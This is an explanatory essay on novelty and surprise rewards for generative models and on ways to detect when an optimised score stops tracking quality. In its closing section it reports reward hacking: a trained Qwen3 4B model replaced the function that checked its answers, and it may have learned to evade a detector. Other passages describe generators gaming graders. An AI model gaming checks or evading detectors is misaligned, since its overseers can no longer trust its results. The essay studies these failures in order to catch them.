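Gwern argues that the network should keep changing because novelty depends on what came before. A fixed model that starts afresh at each request has no record of having just told someone else the same joke. An archive would also provide this memory, but searching it at every step of generation would be slow. He suggests that a few million parameters should be enough because the network only has to memorise. A company could also run one novelty network for all its users, which might have reduced the reward for ChatGPT's mentions of goblins after the first few thousand.

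*Novelty Nets* is a proposal and reports no experiment. If every training example is labelled "already seen", the network may learn to give that answer to everything, so Gwern suggests making artificial "new" examples by slightly altering old ones. This looks risky because it teaches the network that a slightly altered copy is new, and users don't want that kind of variation. Text poses another problem, because a language model has normally fixed the start of a joke before anything shows that the joke is old, whereas many image generators revise the whole picture at each step.

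Even a perfect novelty net would only detect whether something had appeared before. Only the generator's usual objectives would penalise noise, so the steering towards novelty would have to stay weak.

### Curiosity bonuses in training on human feedback

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested a prediction-error bonus on language models in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After each token, a small network takes that token and the frozen reference model's representation of the text before it, and predicts the reference model's representation of the text with the token added. The bonus is half the distance between the predicted and actual representations. The network trains alongside the generator, so familiar continuations become less rewarding.

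The prediction is deterministic because the network is given the next token, so in principle it could learn to predict the representation of gibberish too. A small network is unlikely to manage that for every possible string, so other parts of the reward have to discourage noise. The reward also included a KL penalty and a score from a reward model trained on human preferences for the summarisation task and GPT-4's preferences for the instruction task. Tokens that were already the generator's most probable choice received no bonus, which limited the bonus to about 20% of tokens.

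Sun and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to summarise posts and to follow instructions. The table shows the results for summaries. Variety is the share of distinct word sequences among ten answers to the same prompt.

| Model | Variety before reinforcement learning | Variety, no bonus | Variety, with bonus | Reward score, no bonus | Reward score, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
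| Gemma 2B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 3.33 | 3.49 |

The bonus recovered some of the lost variety, though rarely more than half. The reward score held up on summaries. On instructions, it fell for two of the four models, by at most 0.03. Giving the bonus for every token added no variety for the smaller Gemma model and cut its reward score on summaries from 0.95 to 0.88.

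These scores are limited evidence that quality held, because they come from the same reward model that the training optimised. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4 rated the models trained with the bonus 0.1 to 0.5 points higher out of 10. This is only a partial check, because these were the instruction-following models, whose reward model had learned from GPT-4's preferences. The human raters judged only which set of answers was more varied. The results are encouraging for a modest curiosity bonus alongside a reward for quality, but they give no reason to expect that curiosity could replace that reward.

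### Bayesian surprise

Prediction error measures how improbable an observation was. Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changes someone's beliefs. If h stands for the possible states of the world and x for the observation, it is the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

Bayesian surprise = Σ_h P(h | x) × ln[P(h | x) / P(h)]

Suppose a cook thinks there is a 20% chance that adding salt early makes lentils tough. After an experiment, the cook puts the chance at 90%. The Bayesian surprise is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15 nats.

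If the cook reads a random 20-digit string instead, its surprisal is about 46 nats. But the string is equally likely whether or not salt toughens lentils, so the belief stays at 20%. Every ratio in the formula is then 1, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. Similarly, the first few frames of television static may surprise a viewer who expected a film, but once the viewer knows that the channel shows static, further frames don't change the viewer's beliefs.

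### Using it to search for discoveries

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) used Bayesian surprise to decide which scientific hypotheses a language model should test. The system received a dataset but no research question. It proposed a hypothesis, wrote and ran code to test it, and used the result to choose what to try next.

The system measured belief by asking GPT-4o 30 times whether the hypothesis was true, then 30 more times after showing it the results. If k of n answers are "true" before the test and m of n after it, the average belief moves from (1 + k)/(n + 2) to (1 + k + m)/(2n + 2). With ten answers each time, eight "true" before and one after, it falls from 0.75 to 0.45. The Bayesian surprise in this example, calculated from the full distributions over possible beliefs, is 2.4 nats. The search counted a hypothesis as surprising only if the average crossed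 0.5, and gave surprising hypotheses a reward of 1 and others 0.

New hypotheses grew out of earlier ones as branches of a tree. To choose a branch, the system used a standard formula that balances past success against lack of exploration:

priority = average reward in the branch + C × √(2 ln N_parent / N_branch)

N counts the visits to each part of the tree, and a larger C makes the search explore more. On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than simpler searches and came first on 17 datasets.

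These surprises were measured with GPT-4o, so Agarwal and colleagues also had three people rate each of 1,620 hypotheses, pooled from searches with four different rewards. The other three rewards came from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
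| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring a change in belief worked much better than asking the model whether it was surprised. But people found the resulting hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the rest. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. Another reading is that optimising for surprise increased only surprise.

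The paper calls the raters domain experts, but they did not have to know the subject of the dataset. They had a master's degree or doctorate in a technical or natural science and came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for studies. The figure for those who said they knew the subject well was similar, at 0.62.

### Surprises that were already implied

GPT-4o's prior beliefs in AutoDiscovery ignored what the search had already found. If the search discovered that salt toughens lentils, it could earn a second reward for finding the same with chickpeas and a third with beans. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, criticised this. They gave the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking what it believed, and counted a surprise only if its belief still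 shifted by at least 0.3. The number of surprises fell by 37.5%, because the earlier findings removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number.

A small study with experts supported the same conclusion. Neuroscientists judged earlier findings informative about 13 of 44 supposed surprises, and social scientists said the same about 8 of 32.

The obvious fix, using the updated beliefs in the reward, made no difference to how many real surprises the search found. The reward only affected which branch the system extended. Within a branch, the system still picked at random from a list of untested hypotheses, many of which the earlier findings already implied. The researchers then changed how it picked. They discarded near-duplicates and any hypothesis on which earlier findings had moved the model's belief by more than 0.2, then tested the remaining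 hypothesis least similar to previous findings, much as novelty search would. This produced about 41 more surprises per search than the original method, a gain of 31%. Discarding near-duplicates alone accounted for roughly half of the gain.

This search used GPT-5-mini's beliefs both as a guide and as the measure of success, so the gain shows that the new method finds more of what it optimises. Nobody rated whether the additional findings were valuable.

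### What Bayesian surprise still rewards

Random digits can produce Bayesian surprise if the beliefs are about the digits themselves. For example, the claim that the seventh digit of the next string will be a 4 has a prior probability of 10%, and reading the string shows whether it is true. A 4 yields ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and any other digit yields 0.1, for an average of 0.33 nats per claim. New strings provide an endless supply of such claims. A dataset offers similar trivia, such as whether people with longer surnames in one county own more bicycles, and the answer may be true and unexpected without being something anyone needs to know.

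False evidence changes a model's beliefs just as true evidence does. *AutoDiscovery* checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged 98% of the implementations faithful, but a search for surprise would still favour the faulty 2%. If a fifth of sound experiments and all faulty ones produced a surprise, about 9% of surprises would come from faulty experiments. Weak tests can also easily produce surprises. Most surprises in the study were hypotheses that the model had believed and the data failed to support. A plausible claim about a very small group of people will often fail a statistical test just because the group is small, and the model may take this as disproof.

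The prior beliefs can also be wrong. Under AutoDiscovery's original rule, a model that answered by coin toss before and after the test would register a surprise for about 35% of hypotheses, because its average belief would start near 0.5 and easily cross it. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answers with five levels of belief, because forcing a yes or no exaggerates moderate opinions. They also let the model give no opinion and made the reward depend on the size of the shift in belief.

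Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, had more trouble with priors. Their models proposed claims about two complete tables of machine-learning results, so a program could check every claim. Each claim was that one factor made an effect higher or lower, and a panel of other models estimated how likely this was. At first Yang and Shi asked the panel only for the probability of "higher", although a third outcome, no consistent difference, was also possible. This biased the surprise score according to the claim's direction. In several pre-registered tests, Claude models then appeared to find more surprising truths when they could look at some data first. The gain disappeared when Yang and Shi asked the panel about all three outcomes and rescored the same claims.

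Their corrected score adjusts the panel's estimates to match how often such claims are true:

R = sum over claims of (1 if true, 0 if false) − (adjusted probability)

A claim with a 30% chance of being true scores 0.7 if it is true and −0.3 if it is false. If the 30% is accurate, such claims average zero, so guessing at random gains nothing. This score avoids many of the problems above, but it requires a way to check whether a claim is true, which is rarely available for hypotheses and never for jokes.

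Even R can rise while the output gets less reliable. Yang and Shi also optimised the instructions around the generator to raise another model's ratings of novelty and quality. The resulting instructions banned two types of claim that experts would find obvious, which were also the types most often true. The share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%, yet R rose by 0.88 for Claude Sonnet on one table. Yang and Shi therefore count a rise in R as an improvement only if the share of true claims in the whole set is at least 80% of its level without the change.

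A gentler method met that condition. Claude Sonnet drafted 30 claims and kept ten, with instructions to choose claims it believed but other models would doubt. R rose by 1.77 per set of ten, and the share of true claims rose from 79% to 83%. However, leaving out the ten claims that contributed most reduced the gain in R to 0.07, so the gain may depend heavily on a few facts in one table.

### Varshney's limit

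Requiring quality puts a ceiling on surprise. Franceschelli and Musolesi cite a proof of this for Bayesian surprise by Lav Varshney, from *Mathematical Limit Theorems for Computational Creativity* (2019). The limit can be written as

S(Q) = the largest average surprise of any generator whose average quality is at least Q

Varshney shows that S(Q) resembles a function from information theory that gives the most information a channel can carry on a given power budget. S(Q) can never rise as Q increases, because raising Q only rules generators out. A generator can also mix two kinds of text in any proportion, so the curve can never dip below the straight line between any two of its points.

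Suppose the best available texts are a fresh joke, with a quality of 8 and a surprise of 1 nat, and a baffling joke, with a quality of 2 and a surprise of 3 nats. If the average quality must be at least 8, the highest possible average surprise is 1 nat. If the minimum is 5, an even mixture of the two gives 2 nats, and if it is 2, using only the baffling joke gives 3. Each extra point of required quality therefore lowers the maximum average surprise by a third of a nat.

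The maximum possible surprise also falls as a field accumulates works. Varshney measures surprise by how much one new work changes the distribution of existing works. For a work unlike any of n earlier ones, the surprise is ln(1 + 1/n), which is about 0.095 nats after ten works and 0.001 after a thousand.

The theorem limits the best possible generator, and a real one may be far below that limit. A chatbot that repeats the same 25 jokes could become both more surprising and funnier. Only a generator already at the limit has to give up quality for surprise. Finding out how close a generator is to the limit requires a measure of quality separate from the surprise score.

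## How to detect that the score has stopped tracking the wanted property

Over-optimised text gets higher anomaly scores than ever, so the score alone can't show that it has stopped tracking the wanted property. People's ratings are the best other measurement available, but they are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to run cheaper tests first and keep the ratings for decisions that depend on them.

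### Auditing the scorer before training

The first test checks how the scorer ranks texts of known quality, and it doesn't need a generator. For soup jokes, a basic set would include good jokes, the same jokes with their words shuffled, strings of random tokens, empty texts, one word repeated 50 times, and fluent paragraphs on drainage law. Mean surprisal will rank the random tokens and probably the shuffled jokes above the good ones, so we would learn nothing new from testing it alone. The test should cover the whole reward used in training, including any relevance term, cap or probability floor.

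Swapping the punchlines of two jokes is a harder test for a grader than shuffling words. Every sentence stays fluent and the vocabulary stays the same, but neither joke makes sense any more. If a grader gives the swapped jokes the same scores as the originals, it will also reward unrelated images strung together.

The highest-scoring junk matters more than the average junk, because the optimiser selects for high scores. If 300 junk texts all score below the good jokes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and a best-of-1,000 search can exploit a much lower rate than that. A small rehearsal is therefore a useful way to end the audit. The generator writes several thousand jokes, and someone reads the 20 highest-scoring ones.

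An auditor can test for more specific faults with edited pairs, by changing one feature that has nothing to do with the wanted property and checking whether the score moves. Lange noticed that many captions with very low scores from his humour judge contained what looked like the author's name or tag. He took the captions with an @ sign, deleted the sign and whatever followed it, and scored them again. Across 642 distinct captions, the average score rose by 0.38, or about 0.7 standard deviations (from −0.28 to 0.10). The score went up for 70.5% of the captions and down for 25.8%.

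A signature doesn't make a joke less funny, so the judge had learned to penalise something irrelevant. The penalty may reflect a real pattern in the votes, if voters disliked signed captions or if the people who signed them wrote worse ones. In some captions, the cut may also have removed part of the joke.

This fault would do little harm in training, since a generator gains nothing by leaving out names it wouldn't have written anyway, but it is a reason to look for faults that a generator can exploit. Lange examined the largest disagreement between the judge and people in each of ten cartoons. In five of them, the judge had scored a generic caption above one that depended on a detail of the drawing. The judge also gave low scores to dialect spelling, deliberate typos and upside-down text. A generator can exploit all of this by writing short, tidy lines that would suit any cartoon.

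The obvious edits for testing a grader of originality come from failures in other projects. They include adding a laughing emoji, a second joke, a wizard, or a sentence praising the joke's boldness. None of these should raise the score.

It helps to set the pass mark before seeing the results. For example, the retrained judge that Lange rejected had to score real captions above artificial junk at least 80% of the time. But a judge that passes the audit may still overrate kinds of junk that nobody thought to test.

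### Plotting the score against a held-out judge

Once training starts, the main test is to compare the score with ratings from a held-out judge, a person or model whose ratings never contribute to the score. This requires saving a copy of the generator each time its KL divergence from the reference model has grown by a fixed amount, say 2 nats. Every copy answers the same prompts, and both the score and the judge's ratings are plotted against KL. KL is a better axis than the number of training steps because a higher learning rate reaches the same KL in fewer steps.

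The early copies should be closer together, because the best point can come soon after the start. In one of Lange's runs, the humour score on new cartoons peaked 5% of the way through.

Gao and colleagues drew plots of this kind in 2022, with a large reward model as the judge. To make the curves comparable, they shifted every score so that the starting generator averaged zero. The warning sign is the judge's curve flattening or turning down while the score still climbs. Stopping as soon as the curves separate is too early, because the winner's curse opens a gap from the beginning, even while the text is getting better. A judge's curve that still rises, but more slowly than the score, may therefore not indicate a problem.

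The KL estimate has to use texts from the current generator. Washbourne and colleagues stress-tested a KL penalty while training their model for maths and code, using many texts written by slightly older copies of the model. Answers grew steadily longer without earning better rewards. On texts from an older copy, the log-probability under the current model minus that under the older copy is negative on average, although a true KL divergence is never negative. The researchers' working explanation is that subtracting this negative estimate added a bonus to the reward, which could be larger for longer answers. They dropped the penalty instead of repairing it.

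For best-of-n, a single batch of rated texts gives the whole curve. Sort N texts from the lowest score (i = 1) to the highest (i = N), and let hᵢ be the judge's rating of text i. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

expected rating of the best of n = Σ hᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

The fraction is the chance that text i has the highest score in a random group of n. Suppose people rate five jokes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, listed from lowest to highest score. The expected rating is 2.2 for n = 1, 2.4 for n = 2, 2.1 for n = 3, 1.6 for n = 4 and 1 for n = 5, so picking the higher-scoring of two jokes gives the best expected rating. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this type. When n is close to N, the result depends on one or two texts, so the batch should be several times larger than any n being considered.

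A KL limit found for best-of-n doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted the judge's rating against the score instead of against KL, the two methods looked much more alike.

### Correlation among the highest-scoring outputs

Averages can hide whether the score still ranks texts sensibly. One way to check is to have people rate the highest-scoring 10% of the latest outputs and calculate the correlation between score and rating within that group alone.

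This correlation will almost always be lower than the one across all outputs, even if the scorer is as good as ever. Height says a lot about who in a town will be good at basketball and much less about who is best in a professional team, where everybody is tall. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, then

r_top = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

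where r is the correlation across all outputs and u is the standard deviation of the score in the top group divided by its standard deviation overall. For the top tenth of a normal distribution, u is 0.41. A correlation of 0.6 overall should then shrink to about 0.29.

A correlation of 0.29 within the top tenth is no cause for alarm, but a correlation of zero or below is. Distinguishing 0.29 from zero with reasonable reliability takes about 90 rated texts.

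The groups have to be based on the scorer's marks, not people's ratings. Lange grouped captions by how funny people found them, which can't show what an optimiser would exploit. A caption that people rated poorly but the judge scored highly would fall in the least funny group, which held about 10,000 captions in his training data. Sorting by the judge's score would put it near the top.

### A second scorer

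Checking outputs with a second scorer that isn't part of the reward costs much less than using people. The second scorer should work differently from the first, because two scorers of the same design, trained on the same data, will tend to be wrong about the same texts. If training uses a grader's originality scores, embedding distance between the outputs will show whether the jokes are converging. If training uses surprisal, a grader that checks only whether each joke makes sense will catch noise.

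Shin and colleagues used this check on an image generator. In one experiment, they gave higher rewards to pictures that compress to smaller files. The second scorer was ImageReward, a model that estimates how well a picture fits its prompt. Retraining the generator with a version of GRPO raised the compression reward from −0.515 to −0.111, while ImageReward fell sharply, from 0.98 to −2.00.

The warning sign was much weaker when the reward was an aesthetic score. The aesthetic score rose from 6.18 to 6.67 and ImageReward fell to 0.56 on average, but results varied so much between runs that a single run might well have shown no fall in ImageReward.

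Agreement between two scorers is also weaker evidence than disagreement. For example, graders from three companies gave high marks to the sourdough joke that its reader could not understand.

### Cheap measures of the text

Several warning measures take very little compute to run on every batch. The most common is perplexity under a model that isn't used in training. It rises when noise appears in the text, and people usually take a low value to mean the text is fluent.

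Another experiment by Shin and colleagues shows how badly this can mislead. They trained a small text generator to write 1,024-token passages on a given topic. The reward was a classifier's probability that the passage was about that topic, so it did not measure surprise. The table gives the results for politics.

| Generator | Topic reward | Perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.31 | 42.2 | 5.11 |
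| Retrained with a version of GRPO | 0.46 | 2.3 | 0.55 |
| Retrained with another method, FAV-B | 0.35 | 2.2 | 0.26 |
| Frozen, with trained noise as input | 0.93 | 39.2 | 5.04 |

By perplexity alone, the two retrained generators are far more fluent than the original. In fact they had collapsed into repetition, which is extremely easy to predict. Unigram entropy exposes this. If f_v is the share of a passage's tokens that are the token v, then

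unigram entropy = −Σ f_v ln f_v

A passage that used 166 different tokens equally often would have a value of 5.11. A value of 0.55 corresponds to fewer than two equally common tokens.

Shin and colleagues chose the settings for every method by how well and how steadily the reward rose, without using perplexity or entropy. Either measure would have helped to find gentler settings, which might have avoided the collapse.

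Rewarding surprisal should push perplexity up, but a reward that includes a grader or classifier can push it either way, so a perplexity alarm needs both an upper and a lower limit. Averaging over passages can also hide the problem. If half the passages are loops with a perplexity of 2 and the other half are noise with a perplexity of 882, their average surprisal equals that of ordinary text with a perplexity of 42. Entropy needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, because 1,024 random tokens have an entropy of nearly 6.9.

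The share of distinct words is a simpler measure of repetition. During one of Lange's training runs, the reward rose from 0.73 to 1.05 over the first 200 steps, while the share of distinct words in the captions fell from 0.17 to 0.108 over the whole run. For short texts, the share has to be calculated over many outputs together. A 20-word joke may contain 18 different words, a share of 0.9, but 100 copies of it contain the same 18 different words out of 2,000, a share of 0.009. The pool should also be the same size every time, because larger samples repeat more words.

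Counting templates catches repetition of ideas. Lange read 700 captions for each of two cartoons and sorted them into templates by the joke they used. For a cartoon of a knight at a tailor's, 128 of the 700 captions were remarks about the fitting. The method is slow, and 308 captions for that cartoon and 367 for the other fitted no template.

A quicker way to find new habits is to list the words whose frequency has risen most since training began. The list can reveal a word like "goblin" even if nobody thought to check for it. A person still has to read the list, because some words will be there by chance. In Lange's headline experiment, the rise in "hair" was about three standard errors, and a comparison of several thousand words will usually produce a few rises that large by chance.

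Washbourne and colleagues watched for loops and gibberish while training their model. To detect loops, they cut each answer into chunks and compressed each chunk with a standard algorithm that replaces repeated stretches with pointers to the recent text. They flagged the answer if any chunk shrank to less than 5% of its original size. To detect gibberish, they tracked the share of tokens whose vocabulary numbers were in the top 10% of the range (about 26,000 of 262,272), because unusual tokens tend to have high numbers. This share often rose before other signs of trouble appeared. Because it depends on token numbers, a switch to another language might also raise it.

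A single joke is too short for the compression test. The test would work on a few hundred jokes joined together if the compressor had a longer memory than the 1,024 bytes that Washbourne and colleagues allowed. It would then also detect jokes that copy each other.

The joke about the cat and the Realm of Snacks would pass almost all of these checks, so someone still has to read a sample from every copy. It is better to sample at more than one temperature, because some of Lange's models wrote captions that looked normal only at the temperature he used for evaluation.

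### How many human comparisons are enough

The simplest human test is to show people two jokes for the same prompt, one from the starting model and one from the current copy, and ask which is better. The jokes appear in random order and without labels. If training has changed nothing, the current copy wins 50% of the time.

Suppose we want to notice if its win rate falls to 40%. By the usual conventions, the test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time, counting surprises in both directions, and should catch a real fall of this size 80% of the time. These requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and the number of comparisons is

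n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) / (0.5 − 0.4)]² ≈ 194

With 194 comparisons, the alarm goes off if the current copy wins 83 or fewer. Smaller falls take many more comparisons to detect. A fall to 45% takes 783, while a fall to 30% takes 47.

The calculation assumes independent comparisons, which in practice means 194 different prompts with one verdict each. Asking more people about the same few prompts adds much less information. Lange's 920 rankings came from 46 people and only 20 cartoons. If two people's verdicts on the same cartoon have a correlation of just 0.1 (an invented figure), those rankings carry about as much information as 920 / (1 + 45 × 0.1), or 167, independent ones. Results did differ a lot between cartoons. Participants preferred the human caption to the trained model's 87% of the time on the 13 cartoons where they agreed most, and only 64% of the time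 on the other seven.

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. With ten copies and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Cutting the risk to 0.5% per copy lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of comparisons per test from 194 to 330. The extra comparisons may not be worthwhile, since a false alarm only stops training a little early.

A bigger weakness is that comparing only with the starting model detects decline late. If training first lifts the win rate to 59%, the jokes can get much worse before the rate drops below 50%. Also comparing each copy of the model with the best earlier copy reveals the decline sooner. Comparisons of single jokes also miss repetition, so some comparisons should show people ten jokes from each model.

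### Choosing a checkpoint

Suppose a project trains a generator on a grader's originality scores and saves a copy every 2 nats. A grader from another company serves as a held-out judge, and people make 194 comparisons per copy. The figures below are invented. Both win rates are against the starting model, and the last two columns describe a pool of 100 jokes.

| KL (nats) | Score | Wins, model judge | Wins, people | Perplexity | Distinct words | Commonest template |
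|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 14 | 0.36 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 56% | 57% | 17 | 0.37 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 61% | 59% | 20 | 0.35 | 8% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 64% | 54% | 21 | 0.29 | 19% |
| 8 | 2.3 | 66% | 45% | 18 | 0.22 | 37% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 67% | 33% | 9 | 0.12 | 71% |

The copy at 4 nats is the one to keep, because people like it best and no template accounts for more than 8% of its jokes. Its lead over the copy at 2 nats could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. Someone worried about repetition could therefore use the 2-nat copy and probably lose very little.

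At 6 nats, human judgements alone wouldn't show whether the score has stopped tracking the wanted property, because the difference between 54% and 59% could also be due to chance. The text measures show that it has. The most common template has more than doubled its share, and the share of distinct words has started to drop.

At 8 nats, the current copy wins 87 of its 194 comparisons with the starting model. That is still too many to trigger the alarm, although the copy is clearly worse than the one at 4 nats. Perplexity looks normal at 18, almost the same as at 2 nats, because it is falling as the text changes from slightly odd to very repetitive. Anyone who relied on the score or the model judge would have kept the copy at 10 nats, which loses to the starting model two times in three.

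The 59% is probably a little too high because it is the largest of several noisy figures (the winner's curse). Anyone publishing it should first collect a fresh set of comparisons.

### Whether a model can replace the human judges

Lange's results are a good argument against relying only on model judges, which most projects will want to do because they are much cheaper than people. His judge scored the models' captions above human captions about 60% of the time, but his participants strongly preferred the human ones. Someone relying on the judge alone would have concluded that the models wrote funnier captions than people.

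A held-out model judge can be wrong from the start. Here the judge gave the same 60% to the model before any reinforcement learning, so over-optimisation can't be the explanation.

The gold model in the experiments by Gao and colleagues suited their purpose, which was to study the shape of the curves. It defined what counted as good, so it couldn't be wrong. A project to generate jokes that people will laugh at has no such definition.

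Models can still reduce the number of human ratings. Let the model judge a large number of pairs, have people judge some of the same pairs, and correct for the difference:

corrected win rate = model's rate on all pairs + (people's rate − model's rate, on the pairs both judged)

If the model picks the current copy in 66% of 2,000 pairs, and on the 194 pairs that people also judged, the model picks it in 65% and people pick it in 44%, the corrected rate is 66% minus the 21-point difference, or 45%.

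This removes the model's average bias, but it is more precise than the human ratings alone only if the model agrees with people on more than about three quarters of the pairs. This is because the variance that each shared pair contributes is roughly the share of pairs on which the model and people disagree, while a human verdict alone has a variance of about 0.25. Lange's judge agreed with human ratings on 65%, so in this simple form it would have made the estimate less precise. Agreement also has to be measured on the current copy's outputs, because training moves the generator towards texts on which models and people differ.

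People are not a perfect standard either. Of 42 participants who answered the question, 26 told Lange that at least one cartoon had no caption they found funny, even though every cartoon had a highly rated human caption. Their average age was 26. One human caption made sense only to people who knew that drivers test very fast cars on salt flats. Raters should come from the text's intended audience.

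### When a detector becomes part of the reward

When a detector works, people will be tempted to add it to the reward so that training removes the fault automatically, as Washbourne and colleagues did with their compression test. But the generator can then avoid the flag either by writing better text or by writing bad text that the detector misses. With a limit of 5%, for example, repetition that compresses to 6% gets through. In an earlier experiment, a summariser learned to keep its generic text just under a threshold in this way.

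Researchers tested detectors while training Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on a set of programming problems. They left a loophole that let the model replace the function that checked its answers. With no detector, the trained model cheated on about 79% of new problems. They then used various detectors to flag answers, and either penalised the flagged answers or left them out of training.

The kinds of mistakes a detector makes seem to matter as much as how many it makes. Penalties based on a perfect detector reduced cheating to almost nothing. With a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, cheating averaged 15%, because one run learned to cheat despite the penalty. But penalties based on a detector that read the model's internal activity stopped the cheating completely, even though that detector was right only 80% of the time during training.

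Leaving out the flagged answers worked less well than penalising them, with cheating exceeding 20% in four runs rather than one. Even when the detector was perfect, the model kept trying to replace the checking function more and more often, probably because nothing discouraged failed attempts.

Some detectors also got worse while the model trained. A language model used as a detector was right 67% of the time on answers collected beforehand, but only about 50% of the time during training. In runs where the model being trained learned to cheat, the detector's accuracy dropped by about 16 percentage points from start to finish, while in the other runs it fell slightly or rose. The researchers suspected the trained model was learning to evade detection, but they had too few runs to be sure.

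A detector for disjointed jokes will probably be less accurate than most detectors for cheating on programming tests, because cheating is more clearly defined. Penalising the jokes it flags may still be worthwhile. But once the detector is part of the reward, a low rate of flags is no longer evidence that the text is fine, so someone has to check a sample of unflagged outputs by hand.

At least one detector should stay out of the reward, as the share of rare tokens did for Washbourne and colleagues. Using a held-out judge to choose among six saved copies also puts some optimisation pressure on that judge, but only as much as picking the best of six, whereas a reward acts on every output in training.
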